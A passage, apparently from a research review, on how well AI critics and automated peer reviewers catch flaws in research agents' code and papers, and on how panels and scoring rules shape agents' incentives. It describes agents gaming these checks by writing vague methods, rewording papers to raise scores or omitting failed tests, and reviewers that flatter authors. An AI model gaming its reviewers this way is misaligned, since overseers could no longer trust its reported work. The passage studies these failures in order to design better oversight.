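Dong tested how an added instruction affected an auditor that reads computer code. Claude Haiku 4.5 went through 540 programming problems twice, writing short Python functions to solve them. Dong showed it some of the tests for each problem and hid the others. Dong counted a function as defective if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and as correct if it passed both. There were 110 defective functions, and Dong drew 150 correct ones at random for comparison.

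The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each function alongside its specification and visible tests, and graded each finding as blocking or advisory. A function counted as flagged if the auditor reported a blocking problem in at least one of eight separate readings. Dong then added a sentence telling the auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover.

| Instructions | Recall | False-positive rate | *d′* |
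|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 |
| With the added sentence | 60.9% | 36.7% | 0.62 |

Both rates roughly doubled. The small rise in *d′* may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in recall runs from 19 to 43 points, and with a gain of only 19 points, *d′* would have fallen to about 0.32.

A reader of the auditor's flags might not notice any improvement. If 10% of functions were defective, about 17% of flags would be correct with the original instructions and about 16% with the added sentence.

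The instruction did not clearly lead to better code either. In a smaller comparison with a single reading, it raised the number of flags from 10 to 25 on 56 defective functions and added 7 flags on 56 correct ones. After one revision of the code, the share that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher than with the original instructions, but the confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 12.1.

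Telling the auditor more precisely what to judge appears to have helped more. In a related experiment on scientific code, each program had to carry out one step of a research problem, but the prompt opened with the whole problem. The auditor sometimes faulted a correct program for not solving the rest. When Dong rewrote the prompt to name the step as the task, the false-positive rate fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, recall fell from 87.7% to 72.8%, and *d′* rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

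Three auditor models never flagged 57 of the 110 defective Python functions. Two AI raters later judged that for 44 of those 57, the specification did not settle what the hidden tests required, so the auditors had little basis for flagging them.

Planted defects may be much easier to find than natural ones. Dong also had defects inserted into working functions, and the auditor flagged 90 of the 92 altered functions and 11 of the 92 originals, a *d′* of about 3.2. The planted and natural defects came from different problems, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, experiments with planted errors could overstate how well a critic finds an agent's own mistakes.

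### Which errors critics find in papers

Experiments on whole papers usually rely on planted errors, because nobody has a complete list of the errors a paper already contains. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used language models to plant 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were of four types and three levels of severity. Each altered copy normally contained one error of each type, so that it would not have an unusual number of mistakes. Three AI judges then decided whether each review had identified each error.

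The table gives examples of the errors and the detection rates for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions.

| Type | Subtle example | Blatant example | Found in astrophysics | Found in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A slightly misquoted value | A cited paper's conclusion reversed | 18% | 58% |
| Numbers | Abstract and main text differ in the second decimal place | Percentages add up to more than 100 | 80% | 91% |
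| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | An equation with impossible units | 76% | 91% |
| General | A typo | The abstract contradicts the main text | 73% | 84% |

Citation errors are hard to find without reading the cited paper, and the models seemed to know the machine-learning literature better than that of other fields. Detection generally rose with the severity of the error. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Two small models fine-tuned for reviewing missed nearly all the errors, including the blatant ones, so training a model to write like a reviewer is evidently not enough to make it good at finding errors.

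The effect of instructions depended on the model. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. A 978-line prompt raised Claude's rate to 53% and Gemini's to 37%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. In machine learning, the long prompt helped all three.

A good prompt can also change how a critic works. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, with both prompts. It found 29% of the errors with the single-sentence prompt, when it just read each astrophysics paper and replied. It found 61% with the long instructions, when it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts across the papers. The gain probably reflects both better checking and a greater readiness to object.

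These detection rates cannot be converted to *d′*, because Zubeldia and colleagues measured false positives as the share of a reviewer's flags on unaltered papers that were clearly wrong. That share was below 10% for most systems. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The unaltered papers also had real problems. Skepthical, a system the researchers built from several models and checking tools, raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and only 2.8% of the flags were clearly wrong. A rule that rejected every paper with a valid criticism would reject almost everything, so a useful critic also has to judge how serious each problem is.

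#### Broken reasoning

Errors in reasoning may be harder to detect than wrong numbers. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, studied whether a paper's results support its conclusions and whether those conclusions support its main findings. They had a language model break one of these links in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim, adding an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weakening a result so that it no longer justified the conclusion.

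Dycke and Gurevych's edits produced 391 papers with broken reasoning and another 540 with only harmless changes, such as British spellings or a different layout. They then compared the reviews of each altered paper with those of the original. A reviewer that detects broken reasoning should write more about soundness, make fewer positive statements and give a lower score. None of the 12 automated reviewers showed a significant difference between the two kinds of edit on any of these measures.

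To check that the method could recognize a competent reviewer, they simulated one by adding a comment about the flaw to an existing review and lowering its score. The simulated reviewer differed significantly on all three measures.

The reviewers may still have reacted slightly to the broken reasoning. Harmless edits changed the reviews so much that only about 27% to 57% of the points in two reviews of the same paper matched, and this noise could hide a small effect. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, are also old.

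*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 of these papers to test a review agent that keeps notes as it reads. The agent lists the paper's claims, marks each one as supported, weak or invalid as evidence comes in, and records open questions. Every strength or weakness in its review must cite an entry in these notes. A trained version with 8 billion parameters reported 27% of the planted flaws, compared with 21% for the best alternative, which used a model about 50 times larger.

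This is far below GPT-5.5's detection rates on Zubeldia and colleagues' errors. But all the systems in this test used open Qwen models, so the difference may come from the models as well as the type of error.

### How often the criticism is right

Planted errors can show what a critic misses, but experts are better placed to judge whether its other criticisms are right. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' referees and others from three AI reviewers, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether it was backed by enough evidence.

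| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human for each paper | 92% | 1.39 | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79% | 1.30 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human referee, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. The limit may have kept minor points out of the AI reviews.

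About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no close match in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. They often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading code. One scientist admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes so long.

The most common complaints were about severity. In 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, experts said that a reviewer had ignored the norms of the field, and in 46 they said that its demands were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but the expert explained that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep them internal.

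Another 37 comments described reviewers that said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for that correction. A defender could have settled this by pointing to the equation, but settling the CERN case would have required knowledge of the field.

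People also find it difficult to judge how severe a flaw is. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. But human referees seem to save serious criticism for weaker papers. In *PRISM*, the difference between human reviews of accepted and rejected papers was 2.7 times as large for critical flaws as for minor ones.

### Findings that never reach the score

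A critic may detect a flaw but leave it out of its review. Fang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the ProReviewer agent had failed to report a flaw planted in a paper's conclusion. In 44% of them, the agent had recorded the inconsistency in its log but prioritized other weaknesses in its review. In one case, it marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion overstated the results, but mentioned only missing comparisons and too few ablation studies in the review.

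ProReviewer reported 27% of the flaws in conclusions. If the 50 cases are typical, it would have reported about 59% had it included every flaw it detected. Its training did little to encourage this, because the reward covered valid actions, a complete review, technical depth, specific references to the paper and agreement with human scores, but not reporting the most serious flaw.

Limiting the number of criticisms can make a critic leave out good ones. Kim and colleagues measured what share of the best human criticisms GPT-5.4 also made. When they raised its limit from 5 criticisms to 15, that share rose from 27% to 42%. Under both limits, an AI judge considered about 95% of the model's criticisms correct, significant and well supported. Because the model made about twice as many criticisms under the higher limit, the number that fell short rose slightly, from about 0.2 to 0.3 per paper.

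A critic can also look almost useless if only its blocking findings are counted. In Dong's code audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised blocking problems in only 4 of 110 defective functions, about the same rate as for correct ones. When Dong counted advisory findings too, the model flagged 59% of the defective functions and 34% of the correct ones, a *d′* of 0.64.

Even when a review identifies a flaw, the score may not reflect it. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), three OpenAI models reviewed several groups of papers with fabricated results. When o3 raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it still gave an accepting score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the group. o4-mini did so in 50% to 100% of cases, although it raised such concerns about few papers.

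Jiang and colleagues then asked the models to look for fabricated or unsupported content as part of the review. They tested this prompt on 50 fabricated papers and 50 real conference submissions. The share of papers that at least one model flagged for integrity concerns rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%.

Prompting only for detection did not help much either. The table shows the results for o3, the best of the three models at this task.

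| Prompt | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and detection | 82% | 45% | 1.03 |
| Detection only | 98% | 84% | 1.06 |

o3's accuracy was 67% with the combined prompt and 57% with the other, but its *d′* values were almost the same, so the prompts differed mainly in how readily o3 objected. The other two models did worse, and o4-mini flagged real papers more often than fabricated ones with both prompts. Newer models might do better, but a developer would have to measure this.

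#### Tying findings to the score

Developers can prevent such contradictions by using a fixed rule to turn findings into a score. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a paper with an integrity flag not be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. In the system Dong tested, ordinary code computes the verdict. A blocking finding either stops the work or sends it to a person, depending on the settings.

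When a rule bases acceptance on a critic's flags, the critic's mistakes also affect the decision. A rule that blocked acceptance after any flag from o3's detection-only prompt would have stopped 84% of the real papers.

Suppose a flagged study loses *P* points. On average, sound methods then add

*D* = *P* × (recall − false-positive rate)

to a study's score. This is the same *D* that sound methods had to add to outweigh the *G* points for a positive result. If findings never affect the score, *P* is zero and the critic gives the agent no reason to use sound methods.

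If *P* is 4, a critic with the rates from Dong's original audit gives a *D* of 0.56 points. Adding the sentence to the critic's instructions raises *D* to 0.97. If a positive result is worth 0.7 points, a sound null study would score lower than an unsound positive one under the original instructions but higher under the new ones. A stricter critic can therefore strengthen the incentive for sound work even if its *d′* hardly changes.

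A prompt that is too strict lowers *D*. With o3's rates, the detection-only prompt flags nearly everything, so its *D* is 0.56 points, compared with 1.47 for the combined prompt. For a given *d′*, *D* is largest when the threshold is halfway between the centers of the two bell curves.

A defender can improve *d′* itself, but only if it defeats false criticisms more often than true ones. Suppose a critic has a recall of 61% and a false-positive rate of 37%, as in the second row of Dong's audit. If a defender clears 60% of the wrongly flagged studies and 20% of the correctly flagged ones, *d′* rises from 0.62 to about 1.0. A persuasive defender could also make the scores worse, since clearing half of each group would lower *d′* to about 0.4.

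If each flaw a critic finds lowers the score by a fixed amount, an agent can raise its score by describing its methods vaguely, since the critic then has less to criticize. Treating missing details as flaws would discourage this, but critics sometimes overlook details that are there. A developer could require the critic to name the missing detail and deduct points only after a separate search confirms that it is absent.

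### Whether critics are harder on null results

A critic can improve without narrowing its result gap. If it flags positive and null studies equally often, both lose the same number of points and the gap stays the same, though it does less harm because sound methods now count for more. The gap narrows only if the critic flags positive studies more often than null ones, and it grows if the critic flags null studies more often.

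Human referees in the orthopaedic trial found about twice as many of the planted errors in the null version as in the positive version. If each error found had taken one point off the score, the null version would have scored 0.44 points lower.

An automated critic could easily judge an experiment more harshly for finding no effect, because some objections fit almost any null result. Suppose an agent tests a new way of training a language model and finds no improvement. The critic can object that the experiment was underpowered, meaning too small to detect a real effect, or that the agent tuned the new method badly. It might not raise either objection if the same experiment had found an improvement.

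These objections are sometimes right, because bad tuning of the new method is a good explanation for a null result. It is a poor explanation for an improvement, but the agent may have tuned the older method badly, making the new one look better by comparison. A fair critic would check the tuning of both methods whatever the outcome.

A checklist can bias a critic against null results. The review guidelines in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) include the question "Does the paper clearly outperform relevant baselines?" A critic that treats "no" as a flaw will penalize a null result however well the experiment was done.

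A defender could widen the gap between positive and null studies, because only the defender of a positive study can argue that the effect appeared despite a small sample or noisy measurements. But some critics may be more suspicious of impressive results, which would favor null studies.

#### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have measured whether automated critics treat positive and null results differently. Experimenters could do so by preparing four versions of each study:

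- positive result, sound method
- positive result, flawed method
- null result, sound method
- null result, flawed method

The question, sample size and precision would be the same in all four versions, and both flawed versions would contain the same flaw. The critic would read each version separately, and the experimenters would calculate the critic's recall and false-positive rate for each kind of result.

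The sound versions are needed to tell whether a critic that finds more flaws in null studies is reading them more closely or judging them more harshly. Suppose a critic has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 16% on positive studies. The table shows two ways it might find more flaws in null studies.

| Behavior on null studies | Recall | False-positive rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects more readily | 84% | 50% | 1.0 |
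| Detects flaws better | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |

Both patterns favor flawed positive studies over flawed null ones, but only a critic that objects more readily to null studies also penalizes sound ones. If each flag lowers a score by 4 points, sound null studies would score 1.36 points lower on average than equally sound positive studies. If the critic is instead better at detecting flaws in null studies, the remedy is to make it check positive studies just as carefully.

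The flaw has to be equally serious in the positive-result and null-result versions of a study. An impossible sample size or the wrong statistical test would usually qualify. Poor tuning of the new method would not, because it weakens a null result but not a positive one. Experimenters would also need a fairly large sample. With 200 flawed studies of each kind and recall near 50%, a 10-point difference in recall is about twice its standard error.

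Dycke and Gurevych's papers could be a starting point, although their experiment did not answer this question. In some of their edits, they weakened a result but left the conclusion unchanged, so the two conflict. They also analyzed these edits together with the other kinds. An experimenter could rewrite the conclusion to match the weaker result, then plant the same flaw in the methods of both the original and the rewritten version.

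The same four versions could serve as training data. If developers train a critic by planting errors in published papers, most of its examples will have positive results. Matched pairs would teach it to judge a flaw the same way whatever the result. Lee similarly suggests training reviewers on structured records of failed research so that they recognize errors and implausible claims more reliably, but nobody has tested whether this works.

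#### Criticizing the method first

Developers can avoid much of the problem by hiding the results from the critic at first. The critic would list the flaws in the question, design and analysis plan and grade their severity, and the developers would calculate the method score from that list. The critic would have to raise any objections about sample size or tuning at this stage.

A critic that never sees the results would miss many errors. All three kinds of flaw in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment involve results or the claims based on them, as do percentages that add up to more than 100 and abstracts that contradict the main text. The critic therefore needs a second pass with the full paper.

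The second pass should have narrower rules, to keep the result from influencing the method score again. The critic could report wrong numbers, departures from the plan and conclusions that go beyond the data, and would have to cite the passage for each. It could not add a new complaint about sample size. If a result, such as an implausibly large effect, suggested a hidden flaw in the method, the critic could ask for a check of the data or code. The score would change only if the check confirmed the problem.

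The critic must also have no way to look up the result. An AI research agent did most of the work on Dong's study, and a model from another company reviewed each report. The review prompts stated the claimed result in advance, so Dong tried one review with a prompt that left it out, but two of the files listed for the reviewer contained the result. The reviewer raised six substantive points that earlier rounds had missed, though another ordinary round might have done so too. Later prompts still listed the report but asked the reviewer to work out the result before reading the report, which Dong acknowledges is not blinding. Removing the files that contain the result would be more reliable.

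## Panels of several automated reviewers

A critic that misses a flaw in one run may detect it in the next, and a different model may detect flaws that the first never reports. Developers can therefore use a panel of automated reviewers, and the effect depends on how they combine them.

Suppose three reviewers score a paper 6, 4 and 2 out of 6, and the third points out that the reported sample size is impossible. If the panel's developers average the scores, the paper gets a 4. If they pool the findings, the result is a list of every flaw the reviewers reported, including the impossible sample size. If they let one serious objection block a paper, this paper fails.

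Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI. Three language models scored each of the 253 complete submissions, and the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to human experts (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

### Averaging scores

Suppose each of *M* reviewers gives a study the score it deserves, plus *b* points if the result is positive, plus a random error. The errors have variance *σ*², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average score is then

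(1/*M*²)[*Mσ*² + *M*(*M* − 1)*ρσ*²] = *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*M*]

On the left, *Mσ*² comes from the reviewers' individual errors, and the rest comes from the correlated errors of the *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs of reviewers. Averaging shrinks only the part of the error that the reviewers do not share, so the variance never falls below *ρσ*², however large the panel.

If every reviewer adds *b* points to a positive study, the panel's average is also *b* points higher. The formula does not include this bias. With *σ* = 1, *ρ* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, a panel of five reduces the variance from 1 to 0.68 but leaves the bias at 0.5.

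The panel therefore rewards positive results more consistently than one reviewer does. If two studies are equally good, one positive and one null, and the errors follow a bell curve, a single reviewer scores the positive study higher 64% of the time and the panel does so 67% of the time. A panel of five reviewers with independent errors would do so 79% of the time.

The effect is larger when an agent chooses between two ways of reporting the same study, because errors that the reviewers share about the study's topic or design affect both versions equally. If all the shared error cancels out, the positive version wins 71% of the time with one reviewer and 89% with five.

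Averaging reviewers' scores reduces a preference that only some of them have, because the panel's bias is the mean of its members' biases. If one of five reviewers adds 0.5 points to positive studies and the others add nothing, the panel adds 0.1. A panel therefore helps less when its members have similar preferences.

### How alike automated reviewers are

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured how closely the lists matched. On a scale where 1 means identical, AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews.

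AI reviews of different papers also resembled one another more than human reviews did. Their average similarity was 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for a Claude model, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. Stock phrases explain some of this. One phrase appeared in GPT's reviews of 13.3% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. But the difference between AI and human reviews grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in reviews of the same paper.

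Kim and colleagues, who had scientists rate criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals, also checked how often two reviewers made the same point. They paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from the other. About 21% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AI models, compared with 3% when both were human. The human reviews were about twice as long, which makes any given pair less likely to match and somewhat exaggerates the difference.

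AI reviewers' criticisms overlap, which limits what extra reviewers can add. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, and three together raised 46%. If each had independently found a random 27%, the three would have raised about 61%.

Reviewers who notice the same real flaw should agree, so similar reviews are not necessarily bad. The *ρ* in the variance formula is the correlation between the reviewers' errors, which is hard to measure because nobody knows what score a paper deserves. The correlation between their scores is easier to measure, but it also reflects real differences in quality between papers.

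In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores are noisy, which lowers the second correlation. Even so, the difference suggests that AI reviewers agree partly because they share preferences that human reviewers lack.

Baumann and colleagues also looked at 8,015 real submissions to ICLR 2026 that had received both human-written and AI-written reviews. In a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. People wrote most of the conference's reviews, so the human averages probably covered more reviews per paper, which would account for part of their advantage.

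Tasks with known answers allow a direct measurement of shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two chatbot answers was better. They then calculated each panel's effective size, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

effective size = *M* / [1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*]

A panel's effective size is *σ*², the variance of a single judge's error, divided by the variance of the panel's average. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective size of about 3.5. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, although they came from three companies.

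Reviewing papers is a different task, and models' errors could be more or less correlated on it. The result is still a reason not to treat agreement among a few leading models as strong evidence.

### Disagreeing scores and shared preferences

The three reviewers at Agents4Science disagreed a good deal, although they all had the same prompt. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. The correlation between pairs of reviewers' scores averaged 0.48.

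Bianchi and colleagues give an example of sycophancy in which Gemini called a paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless". A human reviewer suspected that the paper's authors had either left experiments unfinished or presented only the positive results. This one example does not show that Gemini generally prefers positive results.

A developer might hope that reviewers who disagree this much will also have different biases. But reviewers can differ in how generous they are and which papers they like while still giving the same bonus to a positive result, as in this invented example:

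| Study and result | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, null | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Study 1, positive | 3.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Study 2, null | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Study 2, positive | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Reviewer B gives higher scores, and the two reviewers rank the studies differently. Averaging their scores removes that disagreement, but both reviewers add half a point for a positive result, so the average is also half a point higher.

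AI reviewers can disagree widely about papers and still share a bias. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement of how AI had been used. When the statement reported no AI use, six AI reviewers gave average ratings between 3.95 and 8.43 on a scale from 0 to 10. The correlations between their rankings of the papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Yet all six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work.

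The six reviewers tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues likewise all favored confident writing over cautious writing, though their average scores for the confident versions ranged from 3.6 to 8.0. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), every model tested tended to rate a paper higher when its authors came from a stronger institution. Among papers whose ratings differed, 64.5% to 94.2% received the higher rating with the stronger institution, depending on the model.

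Reviewers do not share every bias. In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, only three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision. When asked for a rating without a written review, Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro took off 0.09. A panel averaging the five language models would have taken off 0.21, roughly half of Argon's penalty but more than double Pro's.

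The same study shows why finer scores can make a bias more harmful. One of its reviewers, Jev, returns a probability for each of six rating levels instead of writing text. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers. They then changed one accepted paper's statement at a time to say that an AI agent had done the experiments.

With the new statement, the share of accepted papers that the conference rejected rose by 13 percentage points if it used Jev's most likely rating, and by 77 points if it used the average of the six levels, weighted by their probabilities. The weighted average fell by more than the most likely rating did, and it took 111 different values, so many papers sat just above the threshold. A panel's average is also finer than a single reviewer's rating. Five reviewers who each choose from six levels can produce 26 different averages, so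 ties are less likely to mask a small preference that the reviewers share.

### Pooling every flaw found

A majority vote can discard a correct minority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Pooling all the answers instead of voting keeps the correct minority answers along with all the mistaken ones.

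Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and all the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged either deletion. A research agent that leaves out its failed tests would create a similar gap, and adding more reviewers of the same text may not reveal it.

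Together, the 11 systems listed in the results did not catch all 100 errors, which is further evidence that they tend to miss the same ones. If their misses had been independent and all the errors equally hard to find, they would almost certainly have caught every error between them.

Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 11 systems made 3,641 in total, including duplicates. The original papers had flaws of their own, so some comments that did not match a planted error may have been correct. Without knowing how many were correct, a developer cannot tell whether the pooled list would separate good papers from bad ones.

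Dong did measure false positives for repeated and pooled readings in the code audit described earlier. The table shows how often at least one reading raised a blocking problem, and *d′*, which measures how well the auditor distinguishes defective from correct code. The false-positive rate for a single reading is calculated from other figures in the study.

| Readings of each function | Recall | False-positive rate | *d′* |
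|---|---|---|---|
| One by GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.7% | About 4.5% | 0.45 |
| Eight by GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 |
| Twenty by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.31 |

Repeating the audit nearly tripled recall but barely changed *d′*. Pooling across models raised recall again but also produced many more false alarms, so the measured *d′* fell. Recall and the false-alarm rate are both uncertain enough that the true *d′* may not have fallen. The pool of twenty readings was also less varied than its size suggests, because eight came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave nearly the same verdict each time.

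Repeated readings can still strengthen the incentive for sound work. If a flagged study loses 4 points, sound methods raise the score by an average of 0.25 points with one reading and 0.56 with eight. The gain falls to 0.49 with the twenty pooled readings because, compared with eight, the false-positive rate rose by 20 percentage points and recall by only 18.

Using a better model may help more than pooling more readings. Four readings by GPT-6 Astra alone had a recall of 32.7% and a false-positive rate of 10.7%, a *d′* of about 0.79. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, so the benefit of repeated readings varies by task.

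Pooling reviewers' objections can also widen the score gap between null and positive studies. Suppose each distinct objection lowers a study's score by one point, and each reviewer adds an average of 0.4 more distinct objections to a null study than to an equally sound positive one. The null study then scores 0.4 points lower with one reviewer and 2 points lower with five.

### Letting one objection block

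A rule that lets any reviewer block a paper can stop a flawed study that most of the panel liked. This could help if positive results make reviewers read less carefully, as seemed to happen in the orthopaedic trial, because only one reviewer has to notice the flaw. But the rule also causes more false alarms.

Suppose each reviewer objects to 40% of flawed null studies and 20% of flawed positive ones. Suppose each also wrongly objects to 10% of sound null studies and 5% of sound positive ones. If the reviewers' judgments are independent, the panel blocks these shares:

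| Reviewers | Flawed null | Flawed positive | Sound null | Sound positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 92% | 67% | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 65% | 40% |

With ten reviewers, flawed positive studies rarely escape detection. But the gap between sound null and sound positive studies grows from 5 to 25 percentage points, so an agent has more reason to avoid null results even when its work is good. All these changes would be smaller if the reviewers' judgments were correlated.

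Blocking also gives the most biased reviewer the most power. When five reviewers' scores are averaged, a reviewer biased against null results has a fifth of the influence, but with blocking it can reject every null study by itself.

Developers can require several reviewers, rather than just one, to object before a panel rejects an output. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models judge whether other models' outputs were valid. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs. A rule that let any four models reject an output caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The improvement was limited because most of the models accepted outputs too readily, and no voting rule can catch an invalid output that every model accepts.

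Developers could also let a reviewer block a paper only for a confirmed flaw that would matter whatever the result. A reviewer with only a general complaint that a null study was too small could then lower the paper's score but not block it.

### Which differences between reviewers might help

No published experiment appears to have measured the result gaps of several automated reviewers and then combined the reviewers into a panel. Studies of other errors and biases give some indication of whether it would help to use models from different companies, or to give the reviewers different instructions or evidence.

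#### Models from different companies

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors. But when Hossain and colleagues compared leading models, the average error correlation was almost the same between companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40).

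Mixing strong and weak models did more to make the errors independent. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%, even though its errors were less independent.

Models from different companies may also share preferences about research. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B shared some topic biases when they scored articles in the life and health sciences. The study had no expert scores for comparison, so some of these apparent biases may reflect real differences in quality. If a preference for positive results comes from a scientific literature that leaves out failures, as Lee suggests, using another company's model would not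 remove the cause.

#### Different instructions

Changing the prompt can make a reviewer stricter without changing what it prefers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check answers to difficult questions. They measured leniency as the share of a model's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. A more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

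Hossain and colleagues found no difference in error correlation between judges prompted in the same style and judges prompted in different styles. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried several review prompts in preliminary tests, and the direction and significance of every effect stayed the same.

Changing the steps a model follows may have more effect than rewording its task. In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash deducted 4.12 points for a statement that AI had done all the work when the model had to give a rating immediately, and 0.51 points when it had to write a review first. The same change made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no reviewer's penalty disappeared.

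#### Different evidence

Hiding information from some reviewers has a more predictable effect. If three of five reviewers never see the results and do not guess them, an average bias of 0.5 falls to 0.2. It falls to zero if only those three set the method score. Leysen and colleagues similarly suggest collecting the statement about AI use but not showing it to the reviewer.

Developers could also give some reviewers extra information. Lee proposes comparing reviews written with and without examples of failed research in the prompt, to see whether the examples help models detect errors in methods. Experimenters could measure the reviewers' result gap in the same comparison.

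Pooling can also help more when the reviewers check different things. In another of Dong's experiments, a language model flagged 46% of datasets with planted faults and 2.9% of clean ones. A program that compared each dataset with its documentation flagged 66% of the faulty datasets and none of the clean ones. Together they flagged 80% of the faulty datasets and still only 2.9% of the clean ones.

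## Raising a review score by rewriting the paper

Critics and panels usually judge research from the author's account of it, so an author can raise a score by changing the account without changing the research.

A reviewer that reads only text will give two identical papers the same score, even if one team ran its study badly. It must also score different texts differently to tell good papers from bad ones. Authors can describe most studies truthfully in many ways, so they can look for the description that scores highest.

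Some responses to wording are legitimate. If an author adds a missing sample size, the reviewer learns something about the study. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which examines language models as graders, defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in score between inputs that differ only in surface features irrelevant to their meaning. To test a reviewer for this bias, experimenters can rewrite papers without changing their data or claims and have the reviewer score both versions. The average change is

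E[score | *s*, rewritten] − E[score | *s*, original]

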